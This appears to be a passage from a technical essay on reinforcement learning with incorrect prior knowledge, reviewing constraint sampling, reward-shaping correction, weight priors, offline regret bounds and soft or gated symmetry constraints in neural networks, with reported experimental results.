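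On this test, VBRB's caution reduced its reward by about 21 units when the prior was harmless, or 6% of POT's reward. That is a small loss in return for protection, but the result comes from one small problem, a chain where, as the researchers point out, excessive exploration loses little reward. In a building where some corridors damage the robot, extra exploration could reduce reward far more. The misleading prior was also a uniform one that carried too much weight, and an expert's confident false claim might have produced a different ranking.

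### Dropping constraints that perform badly

A designer can test several assumptions against each other instead of choosing one level of trust in advance. *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Theocharous and colleagues, 2021) does this with constraints on the agent's policy, each of which lists the actions permitted in each state. To use an expert's claim about transition probabilities, the designer would first have to convert it into such a list. For example, "the shortcut is bad" would become "take only the safe route".

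The algorithm, CSRL, creates a separate learner for every constraint and usually adds one with no restrictions. Each episode then has three steps.

1. CSRL picks the learner $k$ with the highest value of $\hat\mu_k + c\sqrt{\ln h/n_k}$, where $\hat\mu_k$ is its average return so far, $n_k$ is the number of episodes it has controlled, $h$ is the total number of episodes, and $c$ sets how strongly CSRL favours learners it has seldom tried.
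2. That learner controls the agent for one episode. The other learners also update from the data, as far as their own constraints permit.
3. CSRL drops the learner if its value estimates have stopped changing, another learner has a higher average return, and a less restricted learner that permits all the same actions is still running.

The last condition in step 3 matters because a learner can meet the other two by mistake. It may seem to have finished when it hasn't, or have a low average because of bad luck. Requiring a less restricted learner to remain ensures that no good policy becomes unavailable. This requirement also means that CSRL can never drop the unrestricted learner.

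This would help a robot with a pessimistic expert, provided that the unrestricted learner doesn't share the expert's prior. The learner limited to the safe route earns 0.7 a trip and has nothing to learn. The algorithm's first step sometimes picks the unrestricted learner, which tries the shortcut and finds that it works 90% of the time. Once the unrestricted learner's average passes 0.7, CSRL drops the restriction. If the designer had supplied only the expert's constraint, CSRL would have no unrestricted learner to switch to.

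Mu and colleagues tested CSRL in four simulated tasks:

- recommending films from five genres, with 12 constraints on how varied the recommendations should be
- choosing among 51 algebra problems for a simulated student, with 13 versions of which problems must come first
- choosing HIV treatments for a new group of patients, with seven constraints based on the best policies for other groups
- landing a spacecraft, with ten constraints based on the habits of pilots of varying skill.

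The next table shows how many episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the highest return observed. SSBAS is an earlier algorithm that selects among learners in a similar way but never drops any. The last column is for an agent that was given the best constraint from the start.

| Task | CSRL | SSBAS | No constraints | Best constraint known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 1,408 | 1,402 | 2,160 | 0 |
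| Algebra | 790 | 2,410 | 16,000 | 360 |
| HIV | 288 | 7,875 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Landing | 580 | 3,011 | 1,600 | 201 |

CSRL beat unrestricted learning in every task, and by a factor of 20 in algebra, which had the most actions to explore. SSBAS was slower than unrestricted learning in the HIV and landing tasks because it had to test the expert's suggestions and could not drop bad constraints. CSRL quickly approached the unrestricted learner's performance even in another version of the HIV task, where every constraint excluded the best policy.

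Comparing the first and last columns shows how much this protection slowed learning when one of the constraints was right. In algebra, CSRL needed 430 more episodes than an agent that knew which constraint to trust. With films and HIV, following the best constraint gave 90% of the top return immediately, while CSRL needed 1,408 and 288 episodes to find it. The delay depends on how many constraints the designer includes. In a further test, CSRL learned faster with five constraints than with 13 when the five included the best one, but did worse when they didn't.

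These figures also leave out some of the risk. CSRL identifies a bad constraint by letting it control whole episodes, which is harmless in a simulator but could harm patients when each episode is a course of HIV treatment. It also compares constraints only by their returns, which don't show which belief was false. If the robot moved to a building where the safe route had closed, the designer could learn little about the shortcut's success rate from a record that one policy had earned more than another.

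### Correcting the knowledge itself

Other methods find the false statement and remove it. Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, work with an agent that has an expert's plan, a list of rooms to visit and items to collect in order. Reward shaping turns the plan into extra reward for making progress. If $\Phi(s)$ is the potential of state $s$, a number that rises with each step of the plan, then a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra

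$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

With a ten-step plan and a maximum reward of 600, each step of the plan adds 60 to the potential. At a discount factor of 0.99, moving from the third step to the fourth earns an extra 57.6.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that extra rewards of this form never change which policy is best. A false plan is therefore more like a soft prior than a hard constraint, since the agent can still learn the right behaviour, though the theorem doesn't limit how long that takes.

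The experiment used a maze with five rooms and two halls, in which the agent collects flags and carries them to an exit for 100 units each. The false plans included flags that didn't exist. The researchers' agent corrects such a plan in three stages:

- *Identifying.* The agent keeps a score for each flag, the number of episodes in which it found the flag divided by the number in which it didn't. A score below 0.3 marks the flag as doubtful.
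- *Verifying.* The next time the agent enters the room where the flag should be, it stops following the plan and searches the room systematically, trying every move from every cell it reaches. It learns nothing about rewards during the search, so that the detour doesn't distort its policy.
- *Revising.* If the agent finds the flag, it resets the score. If it has tried every move without finding the flag, it deletes the flag from its knowledge and computes a new plan.

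The researchers ran the experiment ten times with one, two and three imaginary flags, for 50,000 episodes each time. Throughout the run, the agent that couldn't revise its plan did worse than an agent with correct knowledge. The agent that could revise its plan caught up within a few hundred episodes. Plans with up to eight imaginary flags gave similar results. Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2013), in *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping*, also tested the opposite error, a plan that left out real flags. When the agent found a missing flag, it added the flag to its knowledge, planned again and recovered about as quickly.

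The researchers didn't measure how much the checks hinder an agent whose plan is correct. Early in learning, an agent often misses flags that exist, so some searches would be unnecessary. Each search is limited in length, though, because a room of 25 cells has 100 moves to try, plus the steps spent returning to cells with untried moves. In this maze a search also can't delete a true statement, because the agent finds any flag that is there. To reduce needless searches, the researchers allow checks only after the first few hundred episodes, so an agent with a false plan has to follow it until then.

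The search was also easier than most real checks would be. The agent could jump back to any earlier position, which is possible only in a simulator. Each move always had the same result, so one attempt was enough to check it. Checking a claim that a shortcut works at least 85% of the time takes many attempts and a statistical test such as the one based on $E_n$. The agent must also identify which statement may be wrong. In the maze, each flag was a separate claim that the agent could check in one room, whereas a low return in a large MDP could come from an error in any of hundreds of transition probabilities.

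## What happens when the prior knowledge sits inside a neural network?

An agent that keeps its knowledge as a list of separate claims, such as which flags are in which rooms, can delete a false one. A neural network instead stores what it has learned in thousands or billions of numerical weights, and no single weight stands for "the shortcut works at least 85% of the time". A designer can still build in assumptions by putting a prior on the weights, choosing an architecture that can represent only some environments, or first training the network on other data.

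### Priors on weights

The usual prior on weights, a normal distribution centred on zero, can strongly favour extreme predictions even though it looks neutral. Suppose the last layer of a network adds up 64 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by a weight with a standard normal prior, and treats the sum as the log-odds that the shortcut works. The sum then has a standard deviation of 8, so the prior gives a 57% probability to success rates below 1% or above 99%, and only 6% to the expert's range of 85% to 95%.

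A designer can discover this by drawing random weights and looking at the predictions. Turning an expert's range into a distribution on weights is much harder. Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, call it nearly impossible and say that most researchers simply pick a normal distribution.

In deep Q-learning, a network estimates the total reward that follows each action. Training reduces the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between an action's estimated value and the sum of the reward received and the discounted value of the next state. Bayesian versions usually assume that both the network's weights and these errors are normally distributed.

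If those assumptions were right, the ordinary posterior should work best. Van der Vaart and colleagues tested this by raising the posterior to the power $1/T$. Setting $T=1$ leaves it unchanged, a lower $T$ concentrates it on more probable weights, and $T=0$ keeps only the most probable weights. In four miniature Atari games, reward rose as $T$ fell, even in Breakout, where they had tuned the agent for $T=1$. Researchers call this a cold posterior effect.

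They then tested the assumptions separately. Weights from agents trained on 18 tasks had heavier tails than a normal distribution. A Laplace distribution, which pulls a weight toward zero equally strongly at any distance, fitted much better. For the temporal-difference errors, tests rejected both a normal and a logistic distribution in all 19 tasks examined, and the shape of the errors' distribution varied greatly from task to task.

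Replacing the normal prior with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation raised reward at $T=1$ without any retuning. A prior fitted to the weights of agents trained on other tasks raised it further and, in three of the four games, almost closed the gap between $T=1$ and $T=0$. Neither prior made much difference at $T=0$.

Making the other assumption more accurate reduced the agent's reward. Van der Vaart and colleagues gave the agent an error distribution fitted to each game in advance, which no real learner would have. The agent learned nothing in Asterix, and in every game it earned significantly less than an agent with only the improved prior. They suggest that the fitted distribution's sharp peak makes training unstable, because the distribution's formula is also the quantity that training minimises.

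These results are good evidence that the default prior on weights reduces reward in this kind of agent. They are weaker evidence about false beliefs, because a Laplace prior isn't a belief about any particular door or corridor. The fitted weights also depend on the training method, so they aren't a sample of "true" weights that a correct prior would have to match.

### Regret when the network models the dynamics

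A network can instead predict the next state and reward, which brings the prior closer to transition probabilities. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* analyses an agent that learns such a model from a fixed dataset, plans with the posterior, and only then starts to act. The analysis measures the model's error by the posterior information loss,

$$\mathcal I_N^\pi = \mathbb E_{\theta\sim\text{posterior}}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\rho_\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^*(s,a)\,\|\,P_\theta(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

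Here $P^*$ gives the true distribution of rewards and next states, $P_\theta$ is the model's version with weights $\theta$, and $\rho_\pi$ describes the states and actions that policy $\pi$ meets, with more weight on early ones. The regret is then at most

$$2R_{\max}\,\sup_\pi\sqrt{1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathcal I_N^\pi}{1-\gamma}\right)},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the most that any policy could lose. The factor of 2 appears because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the agent chooses. The division by $1-\gamma$ appears because errors accumulate over the steps that the agent plans ahead.

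No policy can lose more than $R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only when the square root is below one half. This requires an information loss below about $0.288(1-\gamma)$, or 0.003 nats per step at a discount factor of 0.99. If the shortcut really works 80% of the time and the robot has settled on an estimate of 85%, the information loss is 0.009 nats per step. With $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is then 59% of $R_{\max}$, but the actual loss is zero because the shortcut is still the better route.

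As data accumulate, the expected regret is eventually at most

$$2R_{\max}\sqrt{1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{C\,d}{(1-\gamma)N}\right)},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $N$ is the number of recorded transitions and $C$ is an unknown constant. The bound stays flat at first, then drops, and finally shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. If $C$ were 1, a model with 1,000 parameters and a discount factor of 0.99 would need about 348,000 transitions before the bound fell below $R_{\max}$. The paper attributes the flat stretch to the prior, which is all the agent has to rely on until there are enough data. The flat stretch belongs to the bound, though, and an agent with a good prior could do well throughout it.

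The theorem assumes that some setting of the parameters matches the true environment and that the prior gives weight to the whole parameter space. If no setting matches, the information loss can't fall below $\epsilon_{\text{miss}}$, the smallest average KL divergence the model can achieve. With unlimited data, the bound levels off at

$$2R_{\max}\sqrt{1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{C\,\epsilon_{\text{miss}}}{1-\gamma}\right)}+\epsilon_{\text{Bayes}},$$

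where $\epsilon_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the loss from imperfect planning.

The paper applies the theorem to networks with smooth activation functions and suitably truncated priors. But the proof also requires that there be finitely many best parameter settings, each an isolated point. A network with a redundant unit breaks this condition, because the unit's incoming weights can take any value once its outgoing weight is zero. According to the paper, many parameters are likely to be redundant in practice, so I would treat the rate only as a guide for large networks.

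A more practical use of the analysis is to detect misleading posteriors. If the model's predictions are normal distributions with known variances, the information loss splits into the squared error of the average prediction and the disagreement among models drawn from the posterior. If the error is much larger than the disagreement, the posterior is narrow but wrong. The shortcut robot with the false optimistic range would fail this check because, after 1,000 attempts, its estimate is off by 0.35 but its standard deviation is only 0.0004.

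The check can miss a false pessimistic range. If the record contains only safe trips, the model predicts all of them correctly and the estimated loss is zero, although the true loss for a policy that always takes the shortcut is about 0.37 nats. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* treats greater disagreement among models as a sign that the data cover an action poorly, but a confident prior reduces that disagreement.

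In tests on simulated robots, the method used only offline data to predict the reward its own policies would earn. Its average error was 120 on a running task called Half-Cheetah, compared with 470 for an established method, counting only the dataset sizes that passed the check. On a hopping task, the errors were 70 and 550. The test data were deliberately varied, so a false prior about untried actions was unlikely to do harm.

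### Symmetries the network can break

A network's architecture can encode an assumption much more directly than a prior on its weights can. Suppose a building has mirror-image corridors on the left and right. A designer can build a network that always gives both corridors the same success rate. Such a network is equivariant, meaning that when a transformation $g$, here a reflection, is applied to the input, the output transforms in the same way: $f(gx)=g\,f(x)$. If the symmetry is real, the network needs less data, because every trip down one corridor also informs the estimate for the other. If someone leaves a trolley in the right-hand corridor, the assumption becomes false, but it is a hard constraint, so no amount of data can make the network give the two corridors different rates.

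*Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints* (Finzi, Benton and Wilson, 2021) turns architectures that enforce a symmetry into soft priors. Each layer adds a symmetric set of weights $A$ to an unrestricted set $B$, with normal priors of variance $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. The total prior variance is $\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2$ in directions that respect the symmetry, but only $\sigma_b^2$ in directions that break it. The prior therefore favours symmetric solutions for any choice of the two variances, and acts as a squared penalty on departures from symmetry.

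In the two corridors, the model could set the log-odds of success to $a+b$ on the left and $a-b$ on the right, with a very broad prior on $a$ and a prior standard deviation of 0.5 for $b$. Suppose the robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts on the left and 12 of 20 on the right. The strictly symmetric model estimates 0.75 for both, so the robot would take either corridor over a safe route worth 0.7. Under the soft model, the most probable values are about 0.85 and 0.65, so the robot uses only the left corridor. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, these values become 0.89 and 0.61.

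Finzi and colleagues trained networks on simulated physical systems, including a double pendulum. When the symmetry was exact, the soft model did about as well as a strictly symmetric one. When they added wind, which breaks the symmetry slightly, the soft model did better than both the strict model and an unrestricted network. When they built in the wrong symmetry, the soft model matched the unrestricted network, while the strict model failed.

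Results were more mixed for transition models of simulated robots. The researchers trained networks on 50,000 recorded transitions and measured how far the predictions drifted from the real trajectory. The table gives relative errors in percent.

| Steps predicted | Swimmer, unrestricted | Swimmer, soft symmetry | Ant, unrestricted | Ant, soft symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
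| 30 | 1.6 | 1.26 | 11.3 | 13.9 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 2.75 | 16.0 | 20.0 |

Over 100 steps, the soft symmetry reduced the error by 29% for the swimmer but raised it by 25% for the four-legged ant. So a network that could in principle learn to ignore a symmetry may still perform worse with it after 50,000 observations. When Finzi and colleagues used soft symmetries in agents that learn values and policies directly, most of the agents learned faster, but training became unstable on a simulated humanoid. The extra path also requires more computation, and according to *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (2025), designs of this kind often need more parameters to match simpler baselines.

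*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) uses a version that penalises the unrestricted path's output instead of its weights:

$$\mathcal L = \text{prediction error} + \beta\,\mathbb E\,\|f_{\text{free}}\|^2 .$$

This penalty is easier to interpret, because it limits how far the free path can move a prediction. A very large $\beta$ enforces the symmetry, and $\beta=0$ removes the penalty. The paper calls the result a dial and "not a free lunch".

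Its test design illustrates a general problem. The simulated world breaks rotational symmetry along the vertical axis. Training data with only rotations about that axis would never reveal the break, so even the strictly symmetric model would fit them. The data therefore had to include rotations about random axes.

### Dropping a symmetry only where it fails

A trolley in one corridor is a local fault, but Finzi's penalty applies everywhere. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, first show how a local fault can spread. They compare the true MDP with a symmetric one made by averaging rewards and transitions over all the symmetry's transformations. Let $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$ be the errors in reward and in transition probabilities for one state and action, the second in total variation distance. One step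 of planning then introduces an error of at most

$$\delta(s,a)=\epsilon_R(s,a)+2\gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P(s,a),$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. Repeated planning steps carry that error to other states, and the final values can be wrong by up to $\max\delta/(1-\gamma)$ anywhere. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a transition error of 0.01 at a single state and action permits value errors of up to 198, when no two values can differ by more than 200.

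Their remedy is a gate $\lambda(s,a)$ that switches between a symmetric network and an unrestricted one. The bound becomes $\max(1-\lambda)\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is zero if the gate uses the unrestricted network wherever the symmetry fails. Because the bound depends on the worst state-action pair, it can return to its full value if the gate uses the symmetric network at just one pair where the symmetry fails.

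The agent learns the gate from its own experience:

1. It trains a symmetric and an unrestricted model to predict the next state.
2. It measures how much their predictions disagree for each state and action.
3. It labels unusually large disagreements as broken symmetry, usually those more than $\kappa$ standard deviations above the average.
4. It trains the gate to predict these labels, and uses the gate to choose which network supplies the value and the action.

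Chang and colleagues tested the method on a grid with rotational symmetry and up to 40 fixed obstacles, which were left out of the agent's state description. With no obstacles, the gated agent matched a strictly symmetric one. As the number of obstacles rose, the gated agent's lead widened. The strictly symmetric agent deteriorated fastest, and softer methods, including Finzi's, did only slightly better than ordinary deep Q-learning. These results cover 100,000 steps and five runs per setting. Results varied more on simulated robots.

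| Task | Highest final reward | The gated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Unrestricted agent, slightly | Learned fastest |
| Ant | Gated agent | Clearly best |
| Swimmer | Strictly and approximately symmetric agents | Slightly lower |
| Fetch arm, reaching a point | Nearly equal for the gated and symmetric agents | No clear gain |
| UR5e arm, reaching a position and orientation | Gated agent | Stayed stable while the strict agent and one of the softer ones became unstable or collapsed |

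The gate is most useful when a symmetry fails in some places and holds in others. The swimmer's symmetry is nearly exact, so the gate had little to correct. Chang and colleagues add that when something like gravity breaks a symmetry everywhere, the agent mostly falls back on the unrestricted network and gains little.

That fallback depends on the threshold. No matter how wrong the symmetry is, at most a fifth of any set of disagreements can lie two or more standard deviations above their average. With a threshold of $\kappa=2$, the agent would therefore label most transitions as symmetric even if none were. The researchers found that a rough idea of whether violations are sparse or dense is enough to choose $\kappa$, but the designer must have that idea in advance.

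The robot can still misjudge actions it hasn't tried. Suppose the left corridor works half the time because of the trolley, the right one works 90% of the time, and the robot has tried only the left. Both the strict and the soft symmetric models estimate 0.5 for the right corridor too. The robot therefore takes the safe route and gets no data from the right corridor that could make the two predictors disagree.

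### Language models in unfamiliar environments

A language model acquires expectations about doors, tools and games from its training text, without anyone specifying them as a prior. An agent built on such a model may be used in an environment where familiar rules have changed. None of the experiments above involved a language model, so they can't show how readily one would revise its expectations.

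A designer can measure this for a particular model without looking at its weights. The designer can ask the model for the probability that the shortcut works, first with no record and then with a record of 10 successes in 20 attempts. If the answers are 0.9 and 0.7, the model behaves like a Beta prior equivalent to 20 imaginary attempts. That prior would give 0.57 after 50 successes in 100 attempts, so the designer can test the comparison by giving the model this longer record. The designer should also check which route the agent takes, because its stated probability and its behaviour may not agree. The result would apply to that model, prompt and task, and might be quite different for another model.

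### Which guarantees carry over

Cromwell's rule applies only partly to neural networks. A normal prior gives some density to every setting of the weights, but an architecture with a false symmetry may be unable to represent the true environment at any setting. Adding an unrestricted path lets the network represent that environment, but the designer still won't know how many observations the network will need to learn it. With a Beta prior, the designer can calculate that number from the counts.

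Guarantees that depend on an exact posterior are also in doubt, because the posterior over a network's weights is usually approximated with a few separately trained copies or a limited random search. The bounds for Thompson sampling also depend on the distance between the agent's prior and the correct one, which nobody can calculate for a pretrained network. PAC-Bayes bounds are less demanding because they allow any prior on weights chosen without the new data, including one centred on pretrained weights, but they may be too loose to use.

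The test based on $E_n$ adapts well to a neural network because it needs only the network's predictions. Before each attempt, the network outputs a probability of success. The designer divides the probability of the whole record under a uniform prior by its probability under the network's forecasts. A threshold of 20 still limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. If the network keeps forecasting 0.9 while the robot succeeds 10 times in 20, the ratio is about 7,400. The designer can then reject the forecasts without knowing which weights produced them, but only for a route the robot has tried.
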